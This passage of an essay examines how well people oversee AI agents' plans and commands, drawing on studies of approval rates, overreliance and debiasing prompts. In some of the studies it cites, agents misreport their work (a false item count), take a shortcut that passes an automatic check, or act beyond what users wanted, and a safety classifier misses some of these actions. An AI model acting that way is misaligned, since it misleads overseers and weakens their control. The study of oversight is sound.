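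To learn whether people check properly, researchers have to include requests they know are bad. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6 per cent of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The company's automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

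This is strong evidence that people often approve single commands without reading them properly. But the testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to care about damage. Testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain some of the decline. Anthropic was using the results to promote its classifier. The study also had no group that reviewed commands from a human colleague.

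Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presents for approval. This is the published figure closest to the hospital manager's situation, and it counts against the idea that people approve almost anything an AI proposes. But people who choose to see a plan may be unusually careful, and rejecting one can be a way to ask for changes. The figure also doesn't show how many of the approved plans had faults, or how many would have lost to an alternative.

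### What people miss when they oversee agents

Studies of people working with agents show in more detail what goes wrong. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant asked an agent to order a pizza, and the agent added side dishes too. The agent logged that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. In the aquarium task, six runs went wrong because the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

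In the second study, participants used different summaries to judge finished tasks. Several said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable or logical. Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of those steps, compared with 65 per cent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The size of this gap is uncertain because the study was small and the tasks differed between the two displays.

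If the same happens with plans, reviewers could approve the weekend move because its sequence of steps is sensible, even though one of the steps will fail. When the agent asked participants to approve an action, some wanted to be able to suggest an alternative, not just accept or reject it. One thought an agent should compare several options, because otherwise a user might "pick what you see first".

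Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing agents on routine analysis. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly was close to the group's average, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's work.

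These researchers examined agents professionally and knew the right answer. An ordinary user has less time and may face far more material. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent. Their fieldwork shows how errors can escape notice but can't show how often this happens.

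### When people reject good advice

People also sometimes trust algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when this makes their decisions worse, and called this algorithm aversion. Doctors interviewed for *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) were often sceptical of language models' diagnoses because they couldn't see how the models had gathered their evidence.

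In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, doctors who had already made up their minds were more likely to ignore good AI advice than to follow bad advice. When they disagreed with a correct AI diagnosis, they kept their own answer 68 per cent of the time if their trust was low and 40 per cent of the time otherwise. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of wrong diagnoses.

Rejecting good advice is one reason a person with an AI can do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), whose work Recchia and colleagues summarise, analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found that, on average, people working with an AI performed worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They did worse on decision-making tasks but showed gains on tasks that involved creating something. When the AI was better than the person, the pair usually did worse than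 the AI, but when the person was better, the pair did better than either alone.

The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss, so the average may not apply to newer systems. But a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, found a similar limit. Doctors made better diagnoses with an AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion first or second, but did no better than the AI alone.

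An earlier study, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was more hopeful. It found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions and found that people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it involves little checking and becomes less useful as models improve.

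Simple arithmetic shows why review becomes harder to justify as an AI improves. Let p be the share of an AI's answers that are right, u the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides, and c the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. Review improves accuracy only if

(1 − p)c > pu

If an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, review raises accuracy only when the share of its errors that reviewers correct is more than four times the share of its right answers that they override. The tutors who saw only the AI's verdict corrected 34 per cent of its errors and overrode 21 per cent of its right answers, so their review lowered accuracy. If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time, the first share would have to be more than 19 times the second.

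Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a hospital shouldn't. Approving a disastrous database move may cost thousands of appointments, while rejecting a good plan may cost a few days' delay. If H is the harm from a bad plan and L is the loss from rejecting a good one, review is worthwhile when

(1 − p)cH > puL

If an agent's plans are good 95 per cent of the time, a manager who rejects 30 per cent of the bad plans and 20 per cent of the good ones would lower accuracy. But the review would still benefit the hospital, not counting the manager's time, if carrying out a bad plan did more than about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

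Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, although its classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. One reason to do so is that in earlier tests on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier let 17 per cent of the actions through.

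## Does asking reviewers to think of alternatives help?

An easy way to improve a manager's review of the agent's plans is to change the approval prompt. It could include an instruction such as "Describe one other way to move the database" or "Give one reason why this plan might fail". Psychologists call these consider-the-alternative instructions. The agent doesn't have to write a second plan, but the instruction can only work if the manager can think of an answer.

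### Reasons against one's own answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions normally and gave the probability that each answer was right. They then answered ten more, this time writing down every reason they could find for and against both answers before choosing.

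When people answered normally, they were 72.0 per cent confident on average and right 62.9 per cent of the time, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. Listing reasons cut this to 2.8 points. Confidence fell slightly and accuracy rose by 4 points, although that rise could be due to chance. The exercise took about three minutes a question.

In the second experiment, people chose an answer first and then wrote only one or two reasons. Each group also answered some questions without giving reasons.

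| What people wrote | Overconfidence without reasons (points) | Overconfidence with reasons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One reason for their answer | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| One reason against it | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One of each | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Only people who wrote just a reason against their answer reliably improved in calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often people are right. The fall in average overconfidence from 7.4 to 5.2 points could be due to chance, so the benefit of a single reason is modest. People who wrote one reason for and one against improved little, perhaps because their reason against often just qualified the one in favor. Asking a manager for pros and cons may therefore help less than asking only for cons.

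Many people struggled to argue against their own answers. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people asked to write contrary reasons because they wrote only or mostly supporting ones. These people had the rival answer printed on the page, but a manager who sees only the weekend move has to think of the rival as well as argue for it.

The first experiment also showed that people gave their contrary reasons little weight. Their confidence in an answer rose with the strength of the first reason they gave for it (correlation 0.66), but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason they gave for the other answer (0.00). Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to give contrary reasons lowers confidence in general. If so, a manager who follows the instruction might become a little less sure of every plan and reject more good plans as well as bad ones.

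### Why a plea for fairness isn't enough

A hospital could instead tell its managers to be objective. In both experiments in *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One experiment examined how people judge new evidence on a social issue, and the other how they test their impressions of someone's personality.

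In the first experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read research on whether it deters murder. The instruction that worked was to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if its results had pointed the other way. People who already feel fair see nothing to change when told to be fair, but this instruction gives them a specific check to carry out. A manager reading the agent's report of a successful trial copy could likewise ask whether a trial that small would have been convincing if it had failed.

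Lord and colleagues also found that people became less biased when the materials themselves made the opposite possibility more noticeable. An approval screen could do this without instructing the manager, for example by showing what would happen if the hospital kept the old database.

The method has helped some experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it. If the agent says the weekend move will take 40 hours, a manager could list reasons why 40 might be wrong before making their own estimate.

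In Goodman-Delahunty's *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers predicted whether they would achieve their goals in their own cases. Some first gave reasons why they might fail, but this didn't improve their calibration. A lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation, since the lawyers knew their cases well. They may have already thought of these risks before being asked, or they may have given them little weight, as the people answering the general-knowledge questions did.

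Training may have a more lasting effect than a single instruction. Sellier and colleagues (2019) report that people who had played training games made better decisions in a later business case, apparently because they looked less for evidence that confirmed their first idea. The games gave players practice, personal feedback and warnings about biases, none of which a line of text in an approval prompt provides.

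### The alternative has to be plausible

An alternative can help even if it isn't the exact opposite of the focal option. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) builds on the finding that people think an outcome more likely after explaining how it might happen. In its first study, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, then explained why risk-taking might help or harm a firefighter or make no difference. Explaining one possibility shifted their opinions towards it, but explaining a second removed the shift, whichever possibility the second was.

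The second study, with 548 students, was about a football match between two school teams. Students who explained why one team might win easily became more confident in that team. The increase disappeared when they also explained how the same team might win narrowly. They still remembered more facts in that team's favour, so the second explanation changed their judgement without correcting what they remembered.

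In the third study, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams in a division and estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would finish first. Before estimating, most explained how the Expos might do it, and some of them then explained how another team might. One of the seven teams, the Florida Marlins, was new, and almost nobody expected it to win.

| What fans explained | Average chance given to the Expos |
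|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

Considering a plausible alternative removed nearly all the effect of explaining an Expos win, but considering an implausible one hardly changed it. If a hospital manager can think of only an implausible alternative to the weekend move, such as retyping every record by hand, considering it would probably help little.

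But considering the rival only brought estimates back to those of people who had explained nothing, and even those look too high. Fans who explained nothing ranked the Phillies slightly above the Expos on average. If they also thought the Phillies were at least as likely to win, the two teams' chances would add up to at least 92 per cent, leaving no more than 8 per cent for the other five teams. This resembles the market share estimates that add up to more than 100 per cent. Being asked about the Expos may have been enough to make people overrate them.

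The size of the benefit in the hospital therefore depends partly on whether reading an agent's case for its plan affects a manager the same way writing one would. The fans wrote their own explanations, and people may be more attached to arguments they have worked out themselves.

### When alternatives are hard to find

Asking for more alternatives could make things worse. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known outcome was more predictable than it was. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most learned who had won, and some then listed either two or ten ways the other side might have won.

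In the first experiment, with 56 students, those who listed two ways gave the other side a 45 per cent chance, and those who tried to list ten gave it 24 per cent. In the second, 79 students estimated how likely the actual result would have seemed if they hadn't known it:

| What students knew and did | Average probability of the actual result |
|---|---|
| Did not know the result | 48% |
| Knew it, listed nothing | 58% |
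| Knew it, listed two ways it could have differed | 54% |
| Knew it, tried to list ten | 68% |

Sanna and colleagues explain that people treat the difficulty of finding alternatives as evidence that few exist. Students who tried to list ten managed almost nine on average, but found the task much harder than those who listed two did. By the same logic, a manager who struggles to think of five other ways to move a database may conclude that the weekend move is best. The second experiment provides little support for a short list either, because the difference between 58 and 54 per cent could be due to chance.

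There are reasons to doubt the backfire. Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after questions about his work. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (2013) reports that his eighth retracted paper was about how easy thoughts feel when people judge the past. According to the retraction notice, the paper's data were invalid and Sanna alone was responsible. This doesn't show that anything was wrong with the 2002 experiments, but it makes independent evidence more important.

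The proposed mechanism is also in doubt. It comes from a 1991 study, described by Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in which people rated themselves less assertive after recalling 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour than after recalling six. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021) reports a failed attempt to reproduce this finding with 661 people. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more often, could explain all 200 significant results in research on the effect.

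An experiment Sanna did not work on gave mixed support. In *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004) asked basketball fans to explain how the Portland Trail Blazers might win their division. Explaining how a strong rival might win lowered fans' confidence in Portland, but explaining how a very weak team might win raised it above that of fans who had explained only a Portland win. In the baseball study, considering an implausible rival had not helped, but it had not raised confidence either.

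Other participants named two or eight possible winners of a football title or a television award. The effect depended on "need for structure", a person's preference for simple and definite answers. People low in this need thought the favourite less likely to win after naming two rivals than after naming eight. People high in it showed the reverse. Asking for many alternatives might therefore mislead some managers and help others, and a hospital wouldn't know in advance which managers would be misled.

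Asking for only one or two alternatives is a sensible precaution and takes less time. Telling managers why the task could feel hard may also help. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, Sanna and Schwarz (2003) found that a request for 12 alternatives didn't backfire among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. This evidence has the same weakness as the 2002 paper, but the advice is sound anyway. If a manager has never moved a database, failing to think of a better plan is very weak evidence that none exists.

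### Structured comparison

Intelligence agencies have tried to make considering alternatives a set procedure. Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, developed one called the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, marks in a table whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The table also shows which evidence fits every explanation and so can't help the analyst choose between them. Suppose the manager is considering whether the weekend move will work or will fail because old records don't fit the new database. Few patients book at weekends in either case, so that fact can't help the manager decide, but finding that a trial copy rejected 5 per cent of the records could help.

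Trials of the method have been disappointing. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared analysts who had just learned it with others from the same intake who hadn't. Those who used the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probability judgements were slightly less accurate.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Analysts trained in the method skipped some steps. The evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. Lehner and colleagues (2008) found in a small earlier experiment that the method reduced confirmation bias, but only among people without professional experience in analysis.

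The method may have done poorly partly because it marks evidence only as consistent or inconsistent, which discards information about its strength. A faint doubt about the agent's timetable and a failed trial copy would each count as one mark against the weekend move. The method also covers only the possibilities listed at the start, so if the manager leaves out the staged move, even a carefully completed table won't reveal it.

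### Prompts for people with AI advice

Researchers have tested cognitive forcing functions, design features that interrupt quick, intuitive judgement so that people think before they accept AI advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three of them with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. People had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or click to see it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

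None of these designs includes a direct request for an alternative, but people who decide before seeing the AI's answer produce one whenever their own answer differs. Deciding first works for choosing ingredients because most people can do that themselves. But asking a manager to write a full plan for moving the database before seeing the agent's would remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

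In later work, the AI asked people questions. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 108 people 20 questions each about meals for someone with diabetes. People answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally received one of six kinds of support. In 203 cases, a person started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI. In 94 of those cases, the person switched to a wrong answer before receiving any support.

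One kind of support, AI-written questions that prompted people to reflect on the AI's answer, didn't significantly improve accuracy. This group had only 18 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The questions also came after people had seen the AI's answer and responded to it, which may have been too late. Showing the AI's confidence alongside the person's own did improve accuracy, and it took much less effort to read. Recchia and colleagues also found that AI-written research questions didn't help people check GPT-4's answers.

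A more ambitious proposal is to stop the AI from recommending anything. Tim Miller (2023) calls this "evaluative AI". The user suggests possible answers, and the system provides evidence for and against each. For example, a manager could ask about a weekend move and then a staged one, and receive the strengths and weaknesses of both.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this with people who estimated house prices. Compared with giving people a recommendation, this version increased accuracy and reduced overreliance, but people rejected correct advice slightly more often. These users already knew the possible kinds of answer, because a house can only be cheap, expensive or somewhere in between, but a manager who has never heard of a staged move wouldn't think to ask about one.

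Zhang and Reicherts gave airline pilots similar help in deciding where to divert a flight. One version of the system recommended an airport, and another kept an updated table of the surrounding airports and highlighted possible problems at each. With the table, pilots relied less on wrong output, took about as long to decide and liked the system more. They decided faster only when they had both the table and a recommendation.

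This is the most encouraging result for an overseer, because the table reduced wrong acceptance without taking more time or being less popular. But the table showed pilots the other airports, which is more help than asking them to consider alternatives, and pilots already know what makes an airport suitable.

In another study by the same researchers, people chose investment funds. One AI recommended funds, while another asked people to write down their own plan and reasons, then gave feedback. People who wrote a plan first ended up with slightly more diversified investments and made fewer trades. People were evenly split on which system they preferred. Some found it hard work to write out their thoughts, and the recommending AI gave people more new ideas. Zhang and Reicherts suggest that feedback works best when a person has a rough idea but hasn't settled on it.

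### What can a reviewer without expertise do?

People who know a subject well can more easily think of a plausible alternative and may need the prompt less. Among the baseball fans who explained only an Expos win, those who knew more about baseball were less swayed by their own explanation. In the product-launch research, the executives who benefited from a debiasing procedure also had their alternatives defined for them.

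Suppose that thinking of a plausible rival lowers a manager's estimate of the plan's chance of success by 20 percentage points, while trying and failing to find one raises it by 5. If a is the chance that the manager finds a rival, the average reduction is

20a − 5(1 − a) = 25a − 5

The prompt then lowers confidence on average only if a is above 0.2. If a is 0.8, as it might be for someone who has moved many databases, confidence falls by 15 points. For someone who has never moved one, with an a of 0.1, it rises by 2.5 points. These figures are invented, and if the backfire isn't real, the novice's confidence would barely change.

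A novice can still give a reason against the plan without knowing any other plans, for example by answering "What would have to go wrong for patients to lose appointments?" A manager who runs the booking desk may know that some patients have repeat bookings, even without knowing how a database stores them. The manager can then ask the agent or a more experienced colleague about those bookings. Asking the agent for a rival plan, or a colleague to argue against this one, goes further, but the alternative then comes from someone else.

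Every manager also knows one alternative, the fallback. A prompt could ask the manager to describe how the next six months would go if the hospital kept the old database. No experiment has tested this with AI plans, but keeping the old database is plausible and easy to imagine, like the alternatives that worked in Hirt and Markman's studies. The prompt also directs attention to whether the weekend move is better than keeping the old database, which determines whether approving it does harm. It wouldn't lead the manager to the staged move, but it might stop them from approving a weekend move that is worse than doing nothing.

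## Does showing reviewers several AI proposals help?

If the agent wrote plans for both a weekend move and a staged move, a manager could compare them even if they couldn't think of a staged move themselves. The manager wouldn't have to come up with a plausible alternative, which is often the hardest part. But they would have more to read, and the agent would decide which alternatives they see.

The most direct test would be to show some reviewers an AI plan alone and others the same plan alongside alternatives, then compare how often each group approved it. No such experiment appears to have been published. The closest one measured people's beliefs rather than whether they approved a plan.

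### One analysis or several

For *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 people who knew some statistics. Each person considered two research questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Competent analysts could tackle each question in at least nine ways, using different statistical methods or adjusting for different factors, and the results of these analyses ranged from negative to positive.

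For one question, people saw a single analysis by an AI agent. For the other, they saw three or nine, with a chart of the choices behind each. They stated their beliefs before and after. The researchers then calculated the "weight of advice":

(final belief − initial belief) ÷ (displayed result − initial belief)

A weight of 0 means that a person ignored the result, and 1 means that they adopted it completely.

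When people saw only one analysis, it was always one of the two most extreme. They gave extreme results 0.28 less weight when they saw several analyses, and their final beliefs were probably closer to the median of the set. This suggests that a single result can influence people too much even when the agent has made no mistake.

The effect would probably be smaller with an agent's usual plans, which may be fairly typical. When the lone result is always extreme, almost any addition will pull people back towards the middle. The study also doesn't show that people became more accurate, because the median analysis may not be the right one.

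Participants rarely thought of alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked them what they would do next, only six named a specific change to the analysis. One person wanted to try other approaches but wasn't sure "what exactly those would entail". This supports showing people alternatives instead of only asking people to think of them.

To settle the question for plans, researchers could use software tasks that they can run in a test environment, so that they know how each plan turns out. They would randomly assign reviewers to see one of the following:

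- the plan alone
- the plan alone, with extra background material that takes as long to read as a second plan
- the plan beside a rival from the same AI model
- the plan beside a rival from an unrelated source

Every reviewer would be free to reject all the plans they saw, and in some cases every plan would be worse than the fallback. Reviewers would also estimate each plan's chance of success before deciding, since approvals alone don't show whether seeing an alternative changed their opinion of the first plan.

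Such an experiment would need more than 48 people. Suppose 60 per cent of reviewers approve a faulty plan when they see it alone, and 45 per cent approve it when they see it beside an alternative. If each reviewer judged one case, researchers would need about 170 reviewers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

### Answers that disagree

Other studies have shown people several AI answers to a factual question. In Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), *One vs. Many*, 252 people said which European country they thought had the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three AI-written passages. Correct passages named the United Kingdom and incorrect ones named Germany. The table covers people whose first answer differed from the answer in all or most of their passages.

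| Passages | Switched from a wrong answer to the right one | Switched from the right answer to the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two that agreed | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three that agreed | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Three, with one dissenting | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

When all the passages agreed, 54 of 57 people adopted the passages' answer. When one passage dissented, 38 of 54 adopted the majority's answer, and they did so almost as often when the majority was wrong (69 per cent) as when it was right (71 per cent). Disagreement made people more likely to keep their own answer, but it didn't help them tell when the majority was wrong.

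After adjusting for other differences between the groups, Lee and colleagues found that disagreement between passages improved people's comprehension when they read two, but not when they read three. Some people who read three followed the majority. People also did worse when the first passage was wrong. These results come from a single question, so they can't establish that two is the best number of proposals to show reviewers.

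Seeing more answers can give false reassurance if they all come from one model. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025), 19 people each read one GPT-4 answer and, separately, two sets of ten answers to the same question. The number of answers had no statistically significant effect on trust, though a study this small could easily miss one. In interviews, some people said they took agreement among the answers as a sign of accuracy.

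One of the questions shows why that is risky. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. Only Clarissa can have an elder brother, but eight of GPT-4's ten answers opened by naming Keira. GPT-4 is old, and the puzzle is easy for current models, but a manager who asked one agent for ten plans could still see the same mistake in most of them and take the repetition as confirmation.

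### Second opinions

A rival answer can also come from another person. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI judged each review too, and got 15 right. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw the answer of another person who had judged the review without the AI. These second opinions agreed with the AI on 77, 51 or 30 per cent of the reviews, depending on the group.

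Second opinions reduced overreliance by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations, with the largest reduction where disagreement was most common. But they also made people reject more of the AI's correct verdicts, and accuracy didn't change significantly. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, accuracy would have improved only if the rate of accepting wrong verdicts had fallen by more than three times as much as the rate of rejecting correct ones rose.

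The second opinions that disagreed most with the AI also can't have been very accurate. The AI was wrong on 5 of the 20 reviews, so someone who agreed with it on 6 could be right on at most 11, those 6 plus the 5 that the AI got wrong. People in that group got advice that was at best slightly better than a coin toss. Well-informed second opinions might have helped them more.

In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. The label made no reliable difference, and accuracy fell in two of the four groups given second opinions. But the "AI" opinions were the same human judgements relabelled, so the experiment can't show what happens when a second AI shares the first one's errors.

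A third experiment let 336 people request a second opinion. Across everyone who had this option, the results resembled the earlier ones. But when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI, people who requested at least one accepted fewer wrong verdicts without rejecting more correct ones. These people may have been more careful to begin with, although Lu and colleagues compared them with similar people who had no second opinions. If the result holds for plans, letting managers request a rival plan could work better than always showing one, at least for managers who know when they are unsure.

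### Lists that get longer when the AI is unsure

An AI can also vary the number of options it offers. Conformal prediction is a method for doing this with questions that have a fixed set of possible answers:

1. The developer runs the model on examples with known answers and records how poorly the model scored the right answer each time.
2. The developer sets a cut-off that would have kept the right answer in, say, 95 per cent of those examples.
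3. For each new case, the model lists every answer that passes the cut-off.

If the new cases resemble the examples, the list will contain the right answer at least 95 per cent of the time. It might contain one answer for an easy case and four for a hard one.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such lists on three tasks: recognising objects photographed from awkward angles, naming the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. Some people had no help, some saw the AI's top three answers every time, and some saw a conformal list. The researchers designed the two kinds of list to contain the right answer equally often.

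People were more accurate with the conformal lists than with the fixed lists in all three tasks. Conformal lists were shorter on average, at 1.7 answers for the photographs, and people could see from their length how uncertain the AI's prediction was. But no group saw only the AI's top answer, so the experiment doesn't show that a list is better than a single answer.

An agent could follow the same principle by showing one plan for a routine edit and several when its drafts differ in ways that matter. It couldn't offer the same guarantee, because that requires many similar cases with known right answers. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds that even when the guarantee holds, the best way for a person to use such a list is not well defined.

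### What ratings and comparisons tell developers

Developers face a similar question when they decide whether to collect ratings or pairwise choices as training data. A pairwise choice doesn't show whether either answer was acceptable, since a user who prefers the staged move to the weekend move might have rejected both.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that ratings and rankings can also conflict, both for people and for AI judges. The study trained one scoring model on ratings and another on rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a language model. Picking with the rankings-trained scoring model gave a clearly larger improvement when the judges compared answers, but that advantage disappeared when they rated them.

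How often ratings and choices conflict depends partly on how coarse the rating scale is. Suppose raters give scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent of answers respectively. Two unrelated answers then get the same score 26 per cent of the time (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1²), but a rater who has to choose between them will still pick one. Some of those choices reflect real differences that the scale is too coarse to record. Others may reflect differences in style, as they did for Tripathi and colleagues' AI judges.

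### How extra options can mislead

A reviewer who sees three plans can still overlook a fourth. Kardes and colleagues reported in 2002 that people can overrate a whole set of brands as well as a single brand within it. A manager who compares three versions of the weekend move may likewise conclude that the best of them must be good, without considering a staged move or keeping the old database. Comparing the plans with each other won't reveal this error, just as it won't reveal the shared inflation b.

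Adding options can even help the one that already has people's attention. When people compare that option with others, they tend to give extra weight to its unique features. This tendency grows with the number of options, because people get quicker at setting aside the features that all the options share. They like the option more if its unique features are good and less if they are bad.

This matters for a design that some participants in the path maps study requested, in which the agent marks its preferred option and so makes it focal. A manager might then favour the recommended plan more when it is shown with four others than when it is shown with only one.

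An option that nobody should choose can also change the result. In the decoy effect, or attraction effect, an inferior option makes a similar but better option more popular. Hamilton, Hong and Chernev (2007), in *Perceptual Focus Effects in Choice*, demonstrated this with 114 students who chose sunglasses, MP3 players, sofas and mobile phones. Each product had two scores out of 100, such as these:

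| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attribute | 60 | 80 | 75 | 55 | 50 |
| Second attribute | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A and B each have one strength. C is worse than B on the first attribute and equal on the second, so nobody has a reason to prefer it to B. D and E are worse than both A and B. Leaving out the few students who chose C, D or E, the results were:

| Options shown | Chose A rather than B |
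|---|---|
| A and B | 42.9% |
| A, B and C | 26.3% |
| All five | 65.9% |
| All five, with written reasons | 29.7% |

Adding C made B more popular. Adding D and E too made A the favourite, probably because four of the five options scored 60 on the second attribute and A's 80 stood out. Hamilton and colleagues found that A's advantage disappeared when students had to explain their choices in writing. But A's share among these students was still well below 42.9 per cent, so writing reasons did not remove the original decoy effect.

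Researchers disagree about why decoys work. Hedgcock and Rao (2009), in *Trade-Off Aversion as an Explanation for the Attraction Effect*, list several explanations, including that the decoy makes the better option easier to justify. They propose that people find trade-offs unpleasant and welcome a simpler way to decide. In their brain scans, choices between two options that required a trade-off were associated with more negative emotion, which fits their explanation.

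For the hospital, the weekend move might be cheaper and the staged move easier to undo. If the agent adds a second weekend plan that is just as hard to undo but costs slightly more, reviewers may favour the first weekend plan more, even though it hasn't changed. This could happen by accident, because an agent that writes several drafts will often produce near copies of its top choice, some of them slightly worse.

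Even an honest comparison between good options can lead to a worse choice. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a market in which an AI assistant shows each consumer the two products that suit them best. Even if the assistant ranks the best product correctly, the product beside it can lead the consumer to choose worse. This is a theoretical result about shopping, but a manager comparing two AI plans could make the same mistake if the second plan drew attention to a difference that hardly matters.

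### Plans that share a mistake

The earlier estimate of what a second plan is worth assumed a fresh attempt. Two plans from the same model may instead be good or bad together. Let ρ be the correlation between the values of two plans, so that 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are always equally good. The value of the better plan is the average of the two plus half the gap between them. For normally distributed values with standard deviation σ, the average gain from having a second plan to choose from is

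σ√((1 − ρ)/π)

This equals 0.56σ when ρ is 0, as before, and falls to 0 when ρ is 1. Faults behave similarly. If each plan has a probability p of containing a serious fault, and ρ is now the correlation between the two plans' faults, the probability that both are faulty is p² + ρp(1 − p). The table assumes that σ is 50 appointments and p is 20 per cent.

| Correlation | Appointments saved by a second plan | Chance that both plans are faulty |
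|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 18% |

These figures also assume that the manager can tell which plan is better. At a correlation of 0.9, the second plan offers about a third of the benefit of an unrelated one but takes just as long to read.

Using a different model may not be enough to make the plans independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, wrong answers picked at random would have matched a third of the time. The models' wrong answers matched substantially more often, and those of two closely related Meta models matched 97 per cent of the time.

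Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so errors may become more alike as models improve. A hospital that uses the two best models would have fewer errors overall, but the remaining errors could be ones that both models make.

Shared errors can weaken a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Yet for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right.

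The last figure is the best argument for showing people several answers, since the right one was almost always among them. A reviewer who could recognise it would do much better than the vote. But a reviewer who treats agreement as evidence would often choose the popular wrong answer, as 11 of the 16 people who started with the right answer did in the Nobel experiment. These figures come from multiple-choice questions and could be higher or lower for plans, since two plans can share a fault even if they look quite different.

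### The cost of reading more

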